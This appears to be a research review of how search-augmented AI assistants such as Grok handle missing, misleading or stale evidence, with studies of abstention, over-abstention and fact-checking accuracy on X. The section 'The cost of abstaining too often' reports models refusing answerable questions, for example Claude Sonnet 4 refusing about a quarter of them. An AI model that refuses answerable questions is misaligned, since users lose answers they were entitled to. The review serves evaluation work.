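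When evidence was missing, models instructed to abstain answered at most 1% of the time. They did far better than the models tested on the hand-labelled examples, despite being much smaller. The required format may explain part of the difference, because every response had to include a field marked "answer" or "abstain". Even without the instruction, the models rarely answered, except for one that answered 27% of one set of questions.

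The instruction worked much less well when a passage was misleading:

| Method | Answered, with a misleading passage | Answered, with good passages |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58% | 92% |
| Abstain if the passages are insufficient | 42% | 79% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 38% | 79% |
| Abstain if the answer differs from the model's memory | 13% | 33% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the model's memory | 14% | 55% |

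When the passages were misleading, 63% of the answers under the plain instruction repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct. This is the expected result if the models were following the instruction, because a false passage that answers the question is still sufficient by the definition above. An instruction designed to prevent fabrication can't be relied on to stop a model from faithfully repeating a false passage.

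Checking against the model's memory caught more of the planted answers, but the simpler memory check also made the models abstain on half of the questions they had answered correctly under the plain instruction. Both checks also work only if the model has relevant information in memory. When Setiawan's system had no confident answer from memory, it used the answer based on the passages. Models have no memory of breaking news, so neither check would have protected Grok from the Crabtree hoax.

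### When the posts answer half the question

A driver may ask why the bridge closed and when it will reopen, but the posts may answer only one of those questions. Most tests score the whole reply as right or wrong, so they don't show whether the model answered one part properly and invented the other. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) scored each part separately in a small pilot.

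Mohammadi wrote reference material for five scenarios, each with a three-part question. One asked whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the student needs and whether a 70% average is enough. Supplying different portions of the material made 30 cases. Some of the partial versions contained a trap, a tempting but unsupported conclusion about a missing part. Each model answered every case five times.

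| Result | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, with instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parts that the model filled in | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported addition | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

Telling the model to answer only from the material and to point out anything the material didn't cover nearly eliminated gap-filling. The high rates without that instruction therefore mostly reflect what models do when they aren't told how to use the material. Mohammadi counted unsupported claims even if they were true, so the filled-in answers weren't necessarily fabrications.

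The remaining errors were harder to see. The models overstated claims in the material, for instance by turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into an unqualified "no". An assistant searching a social media feed could similarly turn "the bridge may reopen tonight" into "the bridge reopens tonight" and link to a post that seems to support it.

The table probably understates this problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored the replies. When Mohammadi had a stronger model score them, the rate of unsupported additions under the instruction rose from 2% to 17% for Haiku and from 8% to 19% for Llama. Gap-filling was still rare in the stronger model's scoring, at 2% for Haiku and 9% for Llama.

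An assistant can also answer only part of a question without saying that its search found nothing on the rest. Leung and colleagues asked their system what sentences two defendants had received, and it gave only one because the retrieved text lacked the other. Everything in the reply was true, but the system didn't tell the user that it hadn't found the second sentence.

### Questions with a false premise

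Some questions, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", assume something false, so no search can answer them. The assistant should reject the premise, but the search may return pages about tigers and pages about eggs.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions had a false premise, asked about unknown facts such as future events, or were too vague, like "What is the capital of Georgia?" Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but with it the models gave appropriate responses to the unanswerable ones less often.

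The size of that decline depends heavily on one small model, Hermes3-3B (not the Hermes Agent described above). Its rate of appropriate responses to false premises fell from 83% to 34%. The table shows the average rates with and without this model.

| Unanswerable question | Nine models, no search | Nine models, search | Without Hermes3-3B, no search | Without Hermes3-3B, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
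| False premise | 70% | 61% | 68% | 64% |
| Unknown answer | 65% | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| Too vague | 28% | 22% | 27% | 23% |

According to the paper's summary, search increased answer accuracy by 24.0% and reduced abstention accuracy by 12.8%. These are relative changes, equivalent to a gain of 13.3 percentage points and a loss of 7.0 points. Excluding Hermes3-3B removes most of the loss. The models handled vague questions badly even without search. A question about "Anna Berg" that doesn't specify which one is vague in the same way.

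Six of the models abstained on only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when all the relevant documents seemed to support an answer, but on 89% to 99% when all of them indicated that the question had no answer. These were natural search results, so the questions in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Documents indicating that a question had no answer made up only 13% to 22% of what the search returned. A social media feed probably has the same imbalance, because few people post that a bridge isn't being demolished until somebody claims that it is.

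Xie and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by adding ten artificial documents per question to the collection, each saying that the question had no answer. This raised appropriate abstentions by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because these documents ranked too low. Changing the prompt worked better. Telling six models that they could abstain raised their average rate of appropriate abstention from 50% to 60%, and showing them examples raised it to 63%. Each change reduced accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points.

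False premises are harder to recognise on a feed than in a benchmark. As the Crabtree hoax showed, a search for a false name can find posts that support it. A search can also make a true premise look false. If the city announced the demolition five minutes ago, a search that doesn't include the announcement yet will find only posts about repairs. So the assistant should say that it found no post about a demolition, and call the premise false only if it has good evidence against it.

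### When guessing pays

Developers often grade models in a way that rewards guessing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that always guesses when unsure will score higher than an otherwise identical model that admits it is unsure. Developers who train models to do well on such tests are therefore training them to guess.

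A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and abstaining scores 0. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *k*

This is above zero only when:

*p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*)

| Penalty *k* | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | any confidence |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
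| 9 | 90% |

The formula also works in reverse. To make a model answer only above a confidence of *t*, the penalty should be *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). (At 75% that gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2.)

The 52 hand-labelled examples show how much the penalty matters:

| Model | Score at *k* = 0 | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 4 | −12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4 | −6 | −26 |
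| Gemma 2 27B | 5 | −13 | −49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | −14 | −52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | −16 | −58 |

A program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0 in every column. That score would rank last under ordinary grading, but first if three points were deducted for each wrong answer. The penalty should be much larger than three points for an assistant asked to name a murder suspect.

The formula assumes that the model has some information about how likely it is to be right, and models do have this. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) measured the probabilities that models assigned to the words of their own answers. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86 (guessing would give 0.5), yet the models stated both equally confidently.

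Models also use their confidence to decide whether to answer, but they may answer even when it is low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model with no instructions about when to abstain answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. That cut-off is right only if the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.63 times the reward for a correct one. When given a threshold, the model adjusted its behaviour but was slightly more cautious than instructed.

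Guessing is most likely to fail on obscure facts. Kalai and colleagues show that a model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after its initial training if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear there only once. A stranger's birthday can't be worked out from a pattern. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Many questions to a live assistant concern minor people and local events, which appear rarely or never in training text, so what the model learned in training is a poor substitute when the search fails.

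Training a model on examples of "I don't know" doesn't reliably stop it from inventing answers. Joren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 questions, with a fifth of the answers replaced by "I don't know". On one benchmark, the share of questions it declined to answer fell from 11.8% to between 1% and 2%, and the share it answered wrongly rose from 59% to about 75%. The model had apparently learned to answer from the other four-fifths of the examples.

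### The cost of abstaining too often

An assistant that always abstains never invents an answer, but it is useless. Declining to answer when the evidence is sufficient is called *over-abstention*. For example, the assistant might tell the driver it found nothing even though the retrieved posts include the highway authority's announcement.

In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) measured both errors. They wrote 54 answerable questions about fictional companies and people, so that models couldn't answer from their training. They then made 54 unanswerable versions by removing the relevant documents, and six more by introducing contradictions or cutting passages short. They ran everything in Japanese and English, and the table shows the average of the two.

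| Model | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 21.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at declining unanswerable questions, but it also refused a quarter of the answerable ones, including 37% of those in English. GPT-4.1 mini was better at answering the answerable questions but worse at declining the others. Caution and usefulness aren't a simple trade-off, because GPT-5 was almost as cautious as Claude with only a quarter as many unnecessary refusals, while Llama did badly on both measures. These models date from 2025 or earlier and the test is small, so the exact rates matter less than the differences between the models.

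Whether Claude's extra caution is worth its cost depends on how many questions are unanswerable. Compared with GPT-4.1 mini, it avoided wrong answers on 13.4% more of the unanswerable questions but refused 23.1% more of the answerable ones. Assume that the refused answers would have been correct and that the two models are otherwise equally accurate. If a fifth of users' questions are unanswerable, the extra caution pays only when a wrong answer costs about seven times as much as a correct one earns:

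*k* = (0.8 × 23.1) ÷ (0.2 × 13.4) ≈ 7

If half of the questions are unanswerable, the break-even penalty falls to about 1.7. An assistant should therefore be more willing to abstain in the first hour after an attack, when there are few facts to find, than on an ordinary day.

A developer can adjust this balance without retraining the model. Joren and colleagues combined a label for whether the texts were sufficient with the model's estimate of its own confidence, and had the system abstain when the combined score was too low. When the system answered the same share of questions, this improved accuracy over using confidence alone by more than ten percentage points in the best case. In another case, adding the label made no difference because the model answered too few questions correctly.

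Instead of guessing or abstaining, an assistant can search again. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, describe a Google system that breaks a question into parts and keeps searching until it has sufficient text. That suits a question whose answer exists but takes several steps to find. When a question is unanswerable, more searching can make the assistant less likely to abstain. Xie and colleagues gradually raised the number of searches that OpenAI's o4-mini could make from zero to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven, but its rate of appropriate abstentions kept falling, probably because each extra search gave the model more text that looked like an answer. A second or third search for the highway authority's post is sensible, especially given the index gap, but after several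 failures the assistant should report what it searched for and that it found nothing.

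## How often assistants on live platforms get it wrong

The Kirk and Bondi Beach cases show that an assistant on X can make serious mistakes, but not how often it does so. To calculate an error rate, researchers need a fair sample of answers, including correct ones, and someone qualified to judge them. Most field studies lack one or the other. Bobek and colleagues, for example, sorted Grok exchanges by purpose but didn't check whether the replies were correct.

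### Agreement with fact-checkers

The largest study covers Grok and Perplexity, two bots that answer publicly on X. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to the two bots between February and September 2025. They based their accuracy figures on a sample of only 100 posts that human fact-checkers also rated.

The researchers have since revised the paper. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, cite a September 2026 version that has two more authors and is now titled *Fact-checking using AI*. The new version counts 1,555,275 requests and uses a larger sample of posts, which three hired professionals rated.

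| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the sample | 100 | 188 |
| Grok agreed with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers agreed with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |
| Gap | 9.5 points | 1.4 points |

The revision changes the conclusion. In February, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than they agreed with each other. The September gap could easily be chance, since a sample of 188 posts has a margin of error of about seven points either way. But Grok's agreement with the fact-checkers rose by only 3.4 points. More than half of the narrowing came from the fact-checkers agreeing with each other less often in the new sample. The September figure is also for Grok-3, now an old model.

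### From agreement to accuracy

When Grok and a fact-checker disagree, the fact-checker may be mistaken or the claim may be arguable, so an agreement rate of 57.9% doesn't mean Grok was wrong 42.1% of the time.

A simple model shows how far apart agreement and accuracy can be. Suppose every post is either true or false, each fact-checker is right with probability *a*, Grok is right with probability *g*, and they all make their mistakes independently. Two fact-checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

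*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.593, so *a* ≈ 0.72

Grok and a fact-checker agree under the same condition:

*ag* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*) = 0.579, so *g* ≈ 0.68

On these assumptions, Grok was right about 68% of the time and the professionals about 72%, compared with 59% and 76% using the February figures. Grok's estimated accuracy rose much more than agreement did, largely because the professionals look less reliable in the new sample.

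These figures are all estimates, not measurements. The real ratings had more than two categories, so some disagreements may be between "false" and "partly false". Grok's errors and a fact-checker's also aren't independent if both rely on the same mistaken news report.

Comparing the two bots gives a minimum error rate. In the February version, Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one called the claim true and the other called it false. If those claims had a definite answer, one of the bots was wrong each time, so at least 6.8% of their verdicts across all the posts both had rated were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because both bots can make the same mistake.

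Wack and Warren ran a newer comparison on requests from January and February 2026, in which a Perplexity search model rechecked 600 posts. It agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Those percentages leave out Grok's mixed verdicts and the posts that Perplexity couldn't resolve, which makes them look better than the earlier 52.6%.

Mantzarlis (2026) writes in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that Grok may be right more often than wrong across many requests, but he strongly advises against trusting a single answer about breaking news. Accuracy averaged over every topic can be much higher than accuracy in the first hours after an attack. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* contains a similar caution about a benchmark study, because most of the claims in the study were older than the test.

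### Full Fact's 39 errors

In February 2026 Full Fact began testing chatbots on claims it was about to debunk. Its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim and judged the answers. They asked again after publishing their article. In five months they recorded 39 major errors.

Full Fact's list doesn't give an error rate, because Full Fact hasn't published how many questions there were or how many answers were correct. It also chose claims that seemed to need a professional check, which are probably harder than the average question on X.

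The number 39 needs some unpacking too. It counts entries in a list, 33 from before Full Fact published its articles and six from afterwards. One entry can cover up to four models, and a mistake that survived the correction appears twice. Counting each model's answer separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication:

| Model | Wrong answers before publication |
|---|---|
| Grok | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
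| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

If every model got every question, Grok was wrong about twice as often as the next worst.

Images and videos account for 27 of the first 33 entries. In 14 of these, a model identified an AI-generated, edited or otherwise fake image or video as real. In 10, a model gave real material the wrong place, date or event. In two, ChatGPT mistook a video game and an Egyptian television series for real military footage. In the last, Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a market fire AI-generated.

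The published descriptions don't include the posts or pages that the models read, so only a few entries fit a category with any confidence:

| Failure | Example | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Stale answer | Grok said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York | This was true until he took office in January 2026 |
| Source misattribution | Grok said that Mamdani had accused the UK of losing its "moral compass" | He hadn't said it |
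| Source misattribution | Gemini 2.5 Flash credited City of York Council with statements about distress over flag displays | The council hadn't published them |
| Faithful repetition, probably | Gemini 2.5 Flash said that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs | Its links led to fake news articles |
| Fabrication, possibly | Gemini 2.5 Pro said that a traffic jam in Armenia was at the Burning Man festival in Nevada | The detail is specific and has no known source |

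In a third case of source misattribution, ChatGPT falsely credited the Israeli outlet N12. Grok denied that the party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales, which could be a stale answer or the result of a search that missed the statement. No entry is a clear identity misattribution. The closest is Gemini 2.5 Pro's claim that a Gujarati community event in Blackburn was a well-known meeting of Handforth Parish Council.

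Many of the false captions look like claims copied from posts. When Grok and two Gemini models misidentified a gas explosion in Russia as a large fire in Belfast, they may have taken the location from a post or guessed it.

Five of the original errors persisted in at least one model after Full Fact had published its correction:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still accepted an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission.
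- Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the real market fire AI-generated.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro still mistook the September 2025 "Unite the Kingdom" march for the one in May 2026.
- Grok still accepted an AI-generated video of a cost of living protest.
- Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

The sixth entry is Grok's error about Mamdani's office, which appeared only in the second round. By then, Grok had dropped the false quotation, its earlier mistake about him.

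Even with these six entries, the result for the corrections is fairly good. If Full Fact repeated every question and listed every error, 54 of the 60 original wrong answers were gone by the second round. Several of the new answers cited Full Fact's articles.

### The companies' objections

OpenAI told Full Fact that testing through an API, the channel developers use, doesn't reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience. Google said Full Fact had used outdated models through an unrepresentative channel, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. X did not respond.

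OpenAI also objected that the prompts linked to posts instead of supplying the files. This objection matters most because so many of the errors concern pictures, and a model that never received a picture can't have misread it. But a confident answer is still a failure, because the correct response was to report that the image was unavailable.

Google's point about old models has some support, since its two 2.5 models gave 21 of the 28 wrong Gemini answers before publication. But the other seven came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, then part of Google's newest generation, as did two of the errors that persisted. Google's retest is weak evidence about breaking news because it took place after Full Fact had put the corrections online.

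Testing Grok through the API may overstate its accuracy. Renault and colleagues found that API versions of Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot on X did. If that was still true in 2026, people who tagged Grok on X may have received worse answers than Full Fact did.

### One fake video, 312 replies

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation, studied Grok's posts from the first days of the Israel-Iran war in June 2025. Its report, *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), started with about 450,000 posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June. A GPT-4.1 classifier identified nearly 130,000 posts about the war, and nearly half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

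The study's error rate comes from Grok's 312 replies about one AI-generated video. Nobody checked all 130,000 posts for accuracy. The video, which supposedly showed the ruins of Tel Aviv's airport, reached 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted it was real and invited people to ask Grok. Grok contradicted him, but other users kept asking and got different answers, sometimes within the same minute.

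Before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that it showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. The figure rises to 34% if it includes replies that placed the damage at another airport. Both figures are for one video, and there is no reason to expect the same rate for other posts about the war.

Because an assistant's replies to the same question vary, some of the improvement after Full Fact published its articles may be chance. If an assistant gets a question wrong 31% of the time, whatever anyone publishes, a tester who gets a wrong answer and asks again a week later has a 69% chance of getting a right one. The answers that cited Full Fact's articles are better evidence that the corrections helped.

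In the airport case, the correction clearly helped. Grok began citing the Community Note within about a minute of its earliest known appearance, and used it 67 times to call the video inauthentic. A few replies still treated the footage as real. But Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only 3.3% of the posts that people had asked Grok about. Half of those notes appeared more than 7.3 hours after the first request, whereas Grok's median reply took 59 seconds.

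DFRLab also found errors unrelated to pictures. Grok told one user that an account called Daily Iran Military was the official account of Iran's military and told another that it was not. The account had a paid check mark, which may have misled users and possibly Grok.

Grok did much better with a wartime rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli asset and was safe in Israel. The rumour's author had already posted the same story as an April Fool's joke, and the new post had more than four million views. In over 170 replies, Grok consistently said it couldn't verify the claim.

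### Evidence from the 2026 war

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, people again turned to Grok to check what they were seeing. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation*, by the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh, lists errors Grok made during the conflict. Factnameh chose the examples because they were wrong, so they can't show how often Grok made mistakes.

The language of a request can change an assistant's answer. When users asked Grok in English about an AI-generated video of missiles falling in a uniform pattern, it called the video real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and supplied a date. In Arabic, it said the video was unrelated to Iran and linked it to Gaza. Testing in only one language would have missed one of these errors.

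Grok also said that footage of the bombed school in Minab came from a 2014 school attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) offers a possible explanation: several posts had claimed that the Minab material came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. If Grok found one of those posts, it was repeating the post's claim rather than failing to recognise the building.

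ASL19, the organisation behind Factnameh, also collected favourable examples. Grok mentioned Factnameh in three replies on the day before the war and in 147 on the war's first day. By the ceasefire on 8 April, the total had reached 560, in 17 languages. Grok could evidently find professional fact-checks while events were moving fast. But ASL19 looked only at replies that mentioned Factnameh, so its sample omits replies for which Grok found no fact-check, which are the most likely to be wrong.

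Results were also encouraging in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, which wrote a fixed set of 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse. Some of the stories had been circulating for months, so the chatbots had more corrections to find than Grok had on the first day of a war.

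### An AI writer for Community Notes

The most careful favourable evidence comes from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), which studied a system that does more than reply when tagged. X lets developers build AI writers that propose Community Notes for posts users have flagged as misleading, and Li and Bakker ran one from November 2025 to January 2026.

Their system used Grok 4 Fast to search the web and X for evidence. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. Further checks rejected notes with broken links or opinionated wording. The system abstained on 6.9% of the posts because it had too little evidence, and on another 29.0% because people were unlikely to find them misleading.

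It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers. A rating of "helpful" counted as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than the human notes among politically neutral and left-leaning raters, and about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters.

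Even so, X displayed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Timing explains at least part of this. The AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, but the shares that would have qualified for display no longer differed significantly. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, most notes never appear, whoever writes them.

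The volunteers rated helpfulness rather than accuracy, and a clear, neutral and well-sourced note can still be wrong. The best clue about accuracy is the "incorrect" tag, which raters can add when they find a note less than fully helpful. They added it in 24.0% of such ratings for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes, which is not a significant difference. The two kinds of note therefore seemed about equally prone to error, but these percentages are shares of critical ratings and don't measure how many notes were wrong.

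The AI writer had trouble with humour. Raters who criticised an AI note tagged it "not needed" 36.6% of the time, compared with 25.7% for human notes, often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim. The AI also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker suggest adding tools such as reverse image search.

The notes are weaker evidence about searching a live feed than they first appear. Although the system could search X, only 4.2% of its notes cited the platform, compared with 18.7% of the human notes. It cited Reuters and Wikipedia more often. Its success shows mainly that a model can check a post against outside sources when it has time and may decline to answer. (People, meanwhile, cited Grok itself in 2.6% of their notes.)

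*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers supported 86.0% growth in the notes that X displays. It adds that human notes still do well on topics that change rapidly. A live feed is most useful on these topics, and also most likely to mislead.

### Errors in reading images

Many of the mistakes in these studies, including image-recognition errors, would have happened even with a perfect search engine. DFRLab found that Grok had read "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport" in the fake airport video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. In the 2026 war, Factnameh found that Grok had misread a line about "Epstein Island victims" on a picture of a missile as "Death to Israel".

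In a retrieval error, the model relies on the wrong outside information. Grok did this with the same airport video when it attributed the damage to a real but unrelated Houthi missile attack on 4 May 2025. It also defended an AI-generated clip of collapsing buildings by citing CBS News, Newsweek and CNN, whose reports were accurate but didn't show that the clip was genuine. A single reply can contain both kinds of error. Accepting a fake picture could be either kind, since the model may have misjudged the image or relied on its caption.

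Fact-checkers' lists probably make image problems look more common than they are. Wack and Warren classified only 5% of the requests that Grok answered as disputes about whether an image or video was authentic, and 89.8% as disputes about a stated fact. The 5% figure is likely too low, because they searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "is this correct" but not "is this real", a natural way to ask about a picture.

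### The missing rates for each failure

Nobody has yet published separate rates for stale, misattributed and invented answers on a live feed. A study that records only "true" or "false" can't produce them because it doesn't distinguish between the three failures. It also misses misattribution in answers whose verdict is right.

To measure how often answers are stale, judges need to know when each fact changed. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* takes a step towards this by scoring timeliness separately from accuracy. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, but none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. The questions covered topics such as voter ID and asylum support, where the rules change much more slowly than the news on a feed.

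The rate of source misattribution also depends on whether researchers divide by all answers or only by those that name a source. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. If 3 in 100 answers credited the wrong source, the rate would be 3% of all answers but about 10% of those that named a source or gave a link. Identity misattribution is even harder to count, because a judge has to establish whom the original post was about.

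Fabrication is the hardest error for outside researchers to measure. To tell whether an assistant invented a claim or repeated one it found, they need a record of its search results, which only the API supplies. Renault and colleagues found that the API versions performed differently from the public bot, so fabrication rates measured through the API may not apply to the assistant people use.

The companies are in a better position to do this work, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that social media companies and chatbot makers had not even released data on how often people use chatbots to follow current events. X, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not respond to its request for comment.

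## Checking a single answer for the three failures

A reader who doubts an answer can check it without knowing how often the assistant makes mistakes. Take an invented example. At 10 a.m. on a Friday, somebody asks what is happening at Mill Road Bridge. The assistant replies that the bridge is closed (post 1), that Anna Berg, a dentist, is leading a campaign for faster repairs (post 2), and that a lorry crash on the bridge on Tuesday injured two people (post 3). It cites these posts:

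| Post | Author and time | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | City highways department, Tuesday 9 a.m. | "Mill Road Bridge closed until further notice" |
| 2 | A resident, Wednesday 6 p.m. | "Anna Berg is leading our campaign to speed up the bridge repairs" |
| 3 | A driver, Tuesday 8:40 a.m. | "Lorry crash on Mill Road Bridge, avoid", with a photograph |

All three links work, and each part of the answer contains an error.

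### Six checks, in order

The first two checks take seconds, while the last three need new searches.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the answer cite any post? | Answers with no visible evidence | Errors in answers that have links |
| 2. Does the post exist, and who wrote it and when? | Invented links, false source credits | Old claims in new posts |
| 3. Does its text support the claim? | Details that the cited post doesn't contain | Hoaxes and outdated posts |
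| 4. Is there a later correction? | Stale answers, exposed hoaxes | Changes that nobody has posted yet |
| 5. Does the image or video predate the post? | Recycled footage | New footage with a false caption |
| 6. Do two independent details fix the person's identity? | Namesakes, two people merged into one | False claims about the right person |

The bridge answer passes the first check. An answer without links may still be right, but it gives the reader nothing to follow up. Nous Research's "degraded" flag automates a narrow version of this check.

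For the second check, a program can fetch each post and compare its author and date with the answer. Here all three posts exist, but post 1 is three days old, so there may be something newer to find. If the answer had credited the injury count to the highways department, this check would have exposed a source misattribution, because post 3 came from a driver. A missing post is harder to interpret, since its author may have deleted it after the assistant read it.

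Two details in the answer go beyond the text of the posts. Post 3 mentions a crash but no injuries, and post 2 doesn't give Anna Berg's occupation. This doesn't prove that either detail is wrong. Two people may well have been hurt, so for now the injury claim is unsupported rather than proven to be invented.

The fourth check is a search for "Mill Road Bridge reopened", limited to dates after post 1. It finds a highways department post from 8 a.m. on Friday announcing that the bridge is open, so the first claim is stale. The replies and any Community Note under the cited post are also worth reading. If the search had found nothing, it would still have been unclear whether the bridge was closed, because people word corrections unpredictably and the search can miss recent posts.

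A reverse image search finds no copy of the lorry photograph from before Tuesday. An older copy would have shown that the picture wasn't of this crash, though the crash could still have happened. Finding no older copy proves little, because the photograph could be new but falsely captioned, like the footage of the Glasgow fire, or it could be a newly generated fake.

The last part of the answer to check is its description of Anna Berg. The assistant's search also returned a post from a dental practice that employs an Anna Berg, which is probably where the occupation came from. The practice is in another city, and the campaign's own page describes its leader as a teacher at Mill Road School. Both details suggest that the dentist is a different person. As the name-matching calculation showed, one matching detail is seldom enough to identify someone.

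| Claim in the answer | Text of the cited post | Result of all six checks |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is closed | Supports it | Stale since Friday morning |
| Anna Berg is leading a campaign | Supports it | True of the teacher |
| This Anna Berg is a dentist | Doesn't mention it | Wrong person |
| A lorry crashed on the bridge | Supports it | No problem found |
| The crash injured two people | Doesn't mention it | Unsupported |

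A reader who stopped after the third check would have accepted the stale claim. A program that compared the answer with everything the search returned, instead of with the cited posts, could also have accepted the claim about the dentist, because one of the returned posts describes a dentist named Anna Berg.

### Automatic support checking

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the third check. A language model first splits each sentence of an answer into separate claims, without seeing the retrieved text, so the text can't influence how it words them. The system then compares each claim with overlapping chunks of the text, and afterwards with the whole text in case the evidence is spread across several places. On a feed, one post may name the bridge while a reply beneath it reads "open again", and it takes both to support the claim that the bridge has reopened.

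Each claim gets one of three labels: supported, contradicted or absent. A single contradicted or absent claim flags the whole answer. The labels describe only how the claim relates to the retrieved text, so a true statement that the text doesn't contain counts as absent, and a hoax that the text repeats counts as supported.

A claim has to make sense on its own before a program can check it. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected test statements from 14 fact-checking datasets and discarded about 42% of them because a language model judged them ambiguous or impossible to verify as written. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't specify what "this" is. Similarly, "It reopened this morning" doesn't specify what reopened.

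Splitting an answer into separate claims can also hide an identity error. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a short biography of Dick Hanley, written by a Llama model, that said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The first date belongs to a swimmer and the second to an American football figure with the same name. Wikipedia supports each claim separately, so a standard claim-by-claim measure scored the biography at 100%. Another biography, of John Hemming, combined three men and also scored 100%.

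Chiang and Lee's remedy is to group the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, find the real person who fits them best, and check the whole group against that person's page. This lowered John Hemming's score to 71%. For the bridge answer, their method would mean checking "is a dentist" and "is leading a campaign" against the same Anna Berg. The method depends on Wikipedia having a separate page for each namesake, but a feed may have only a few posts about each.

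*Molecular Facts* (2024) describes a related method that adds an identifying detail, such as a profession, birth year or location, to a claim before checking it. "Anna Berg is leading a campaign" becomes "Anna Berg, the dentist, is leading a campaign", which post 2 no longer fully supports. But the method relies on a language model to recognize from its training that several people share the name. That works for celebrities but probably not for two private citizens called Anna Berg.

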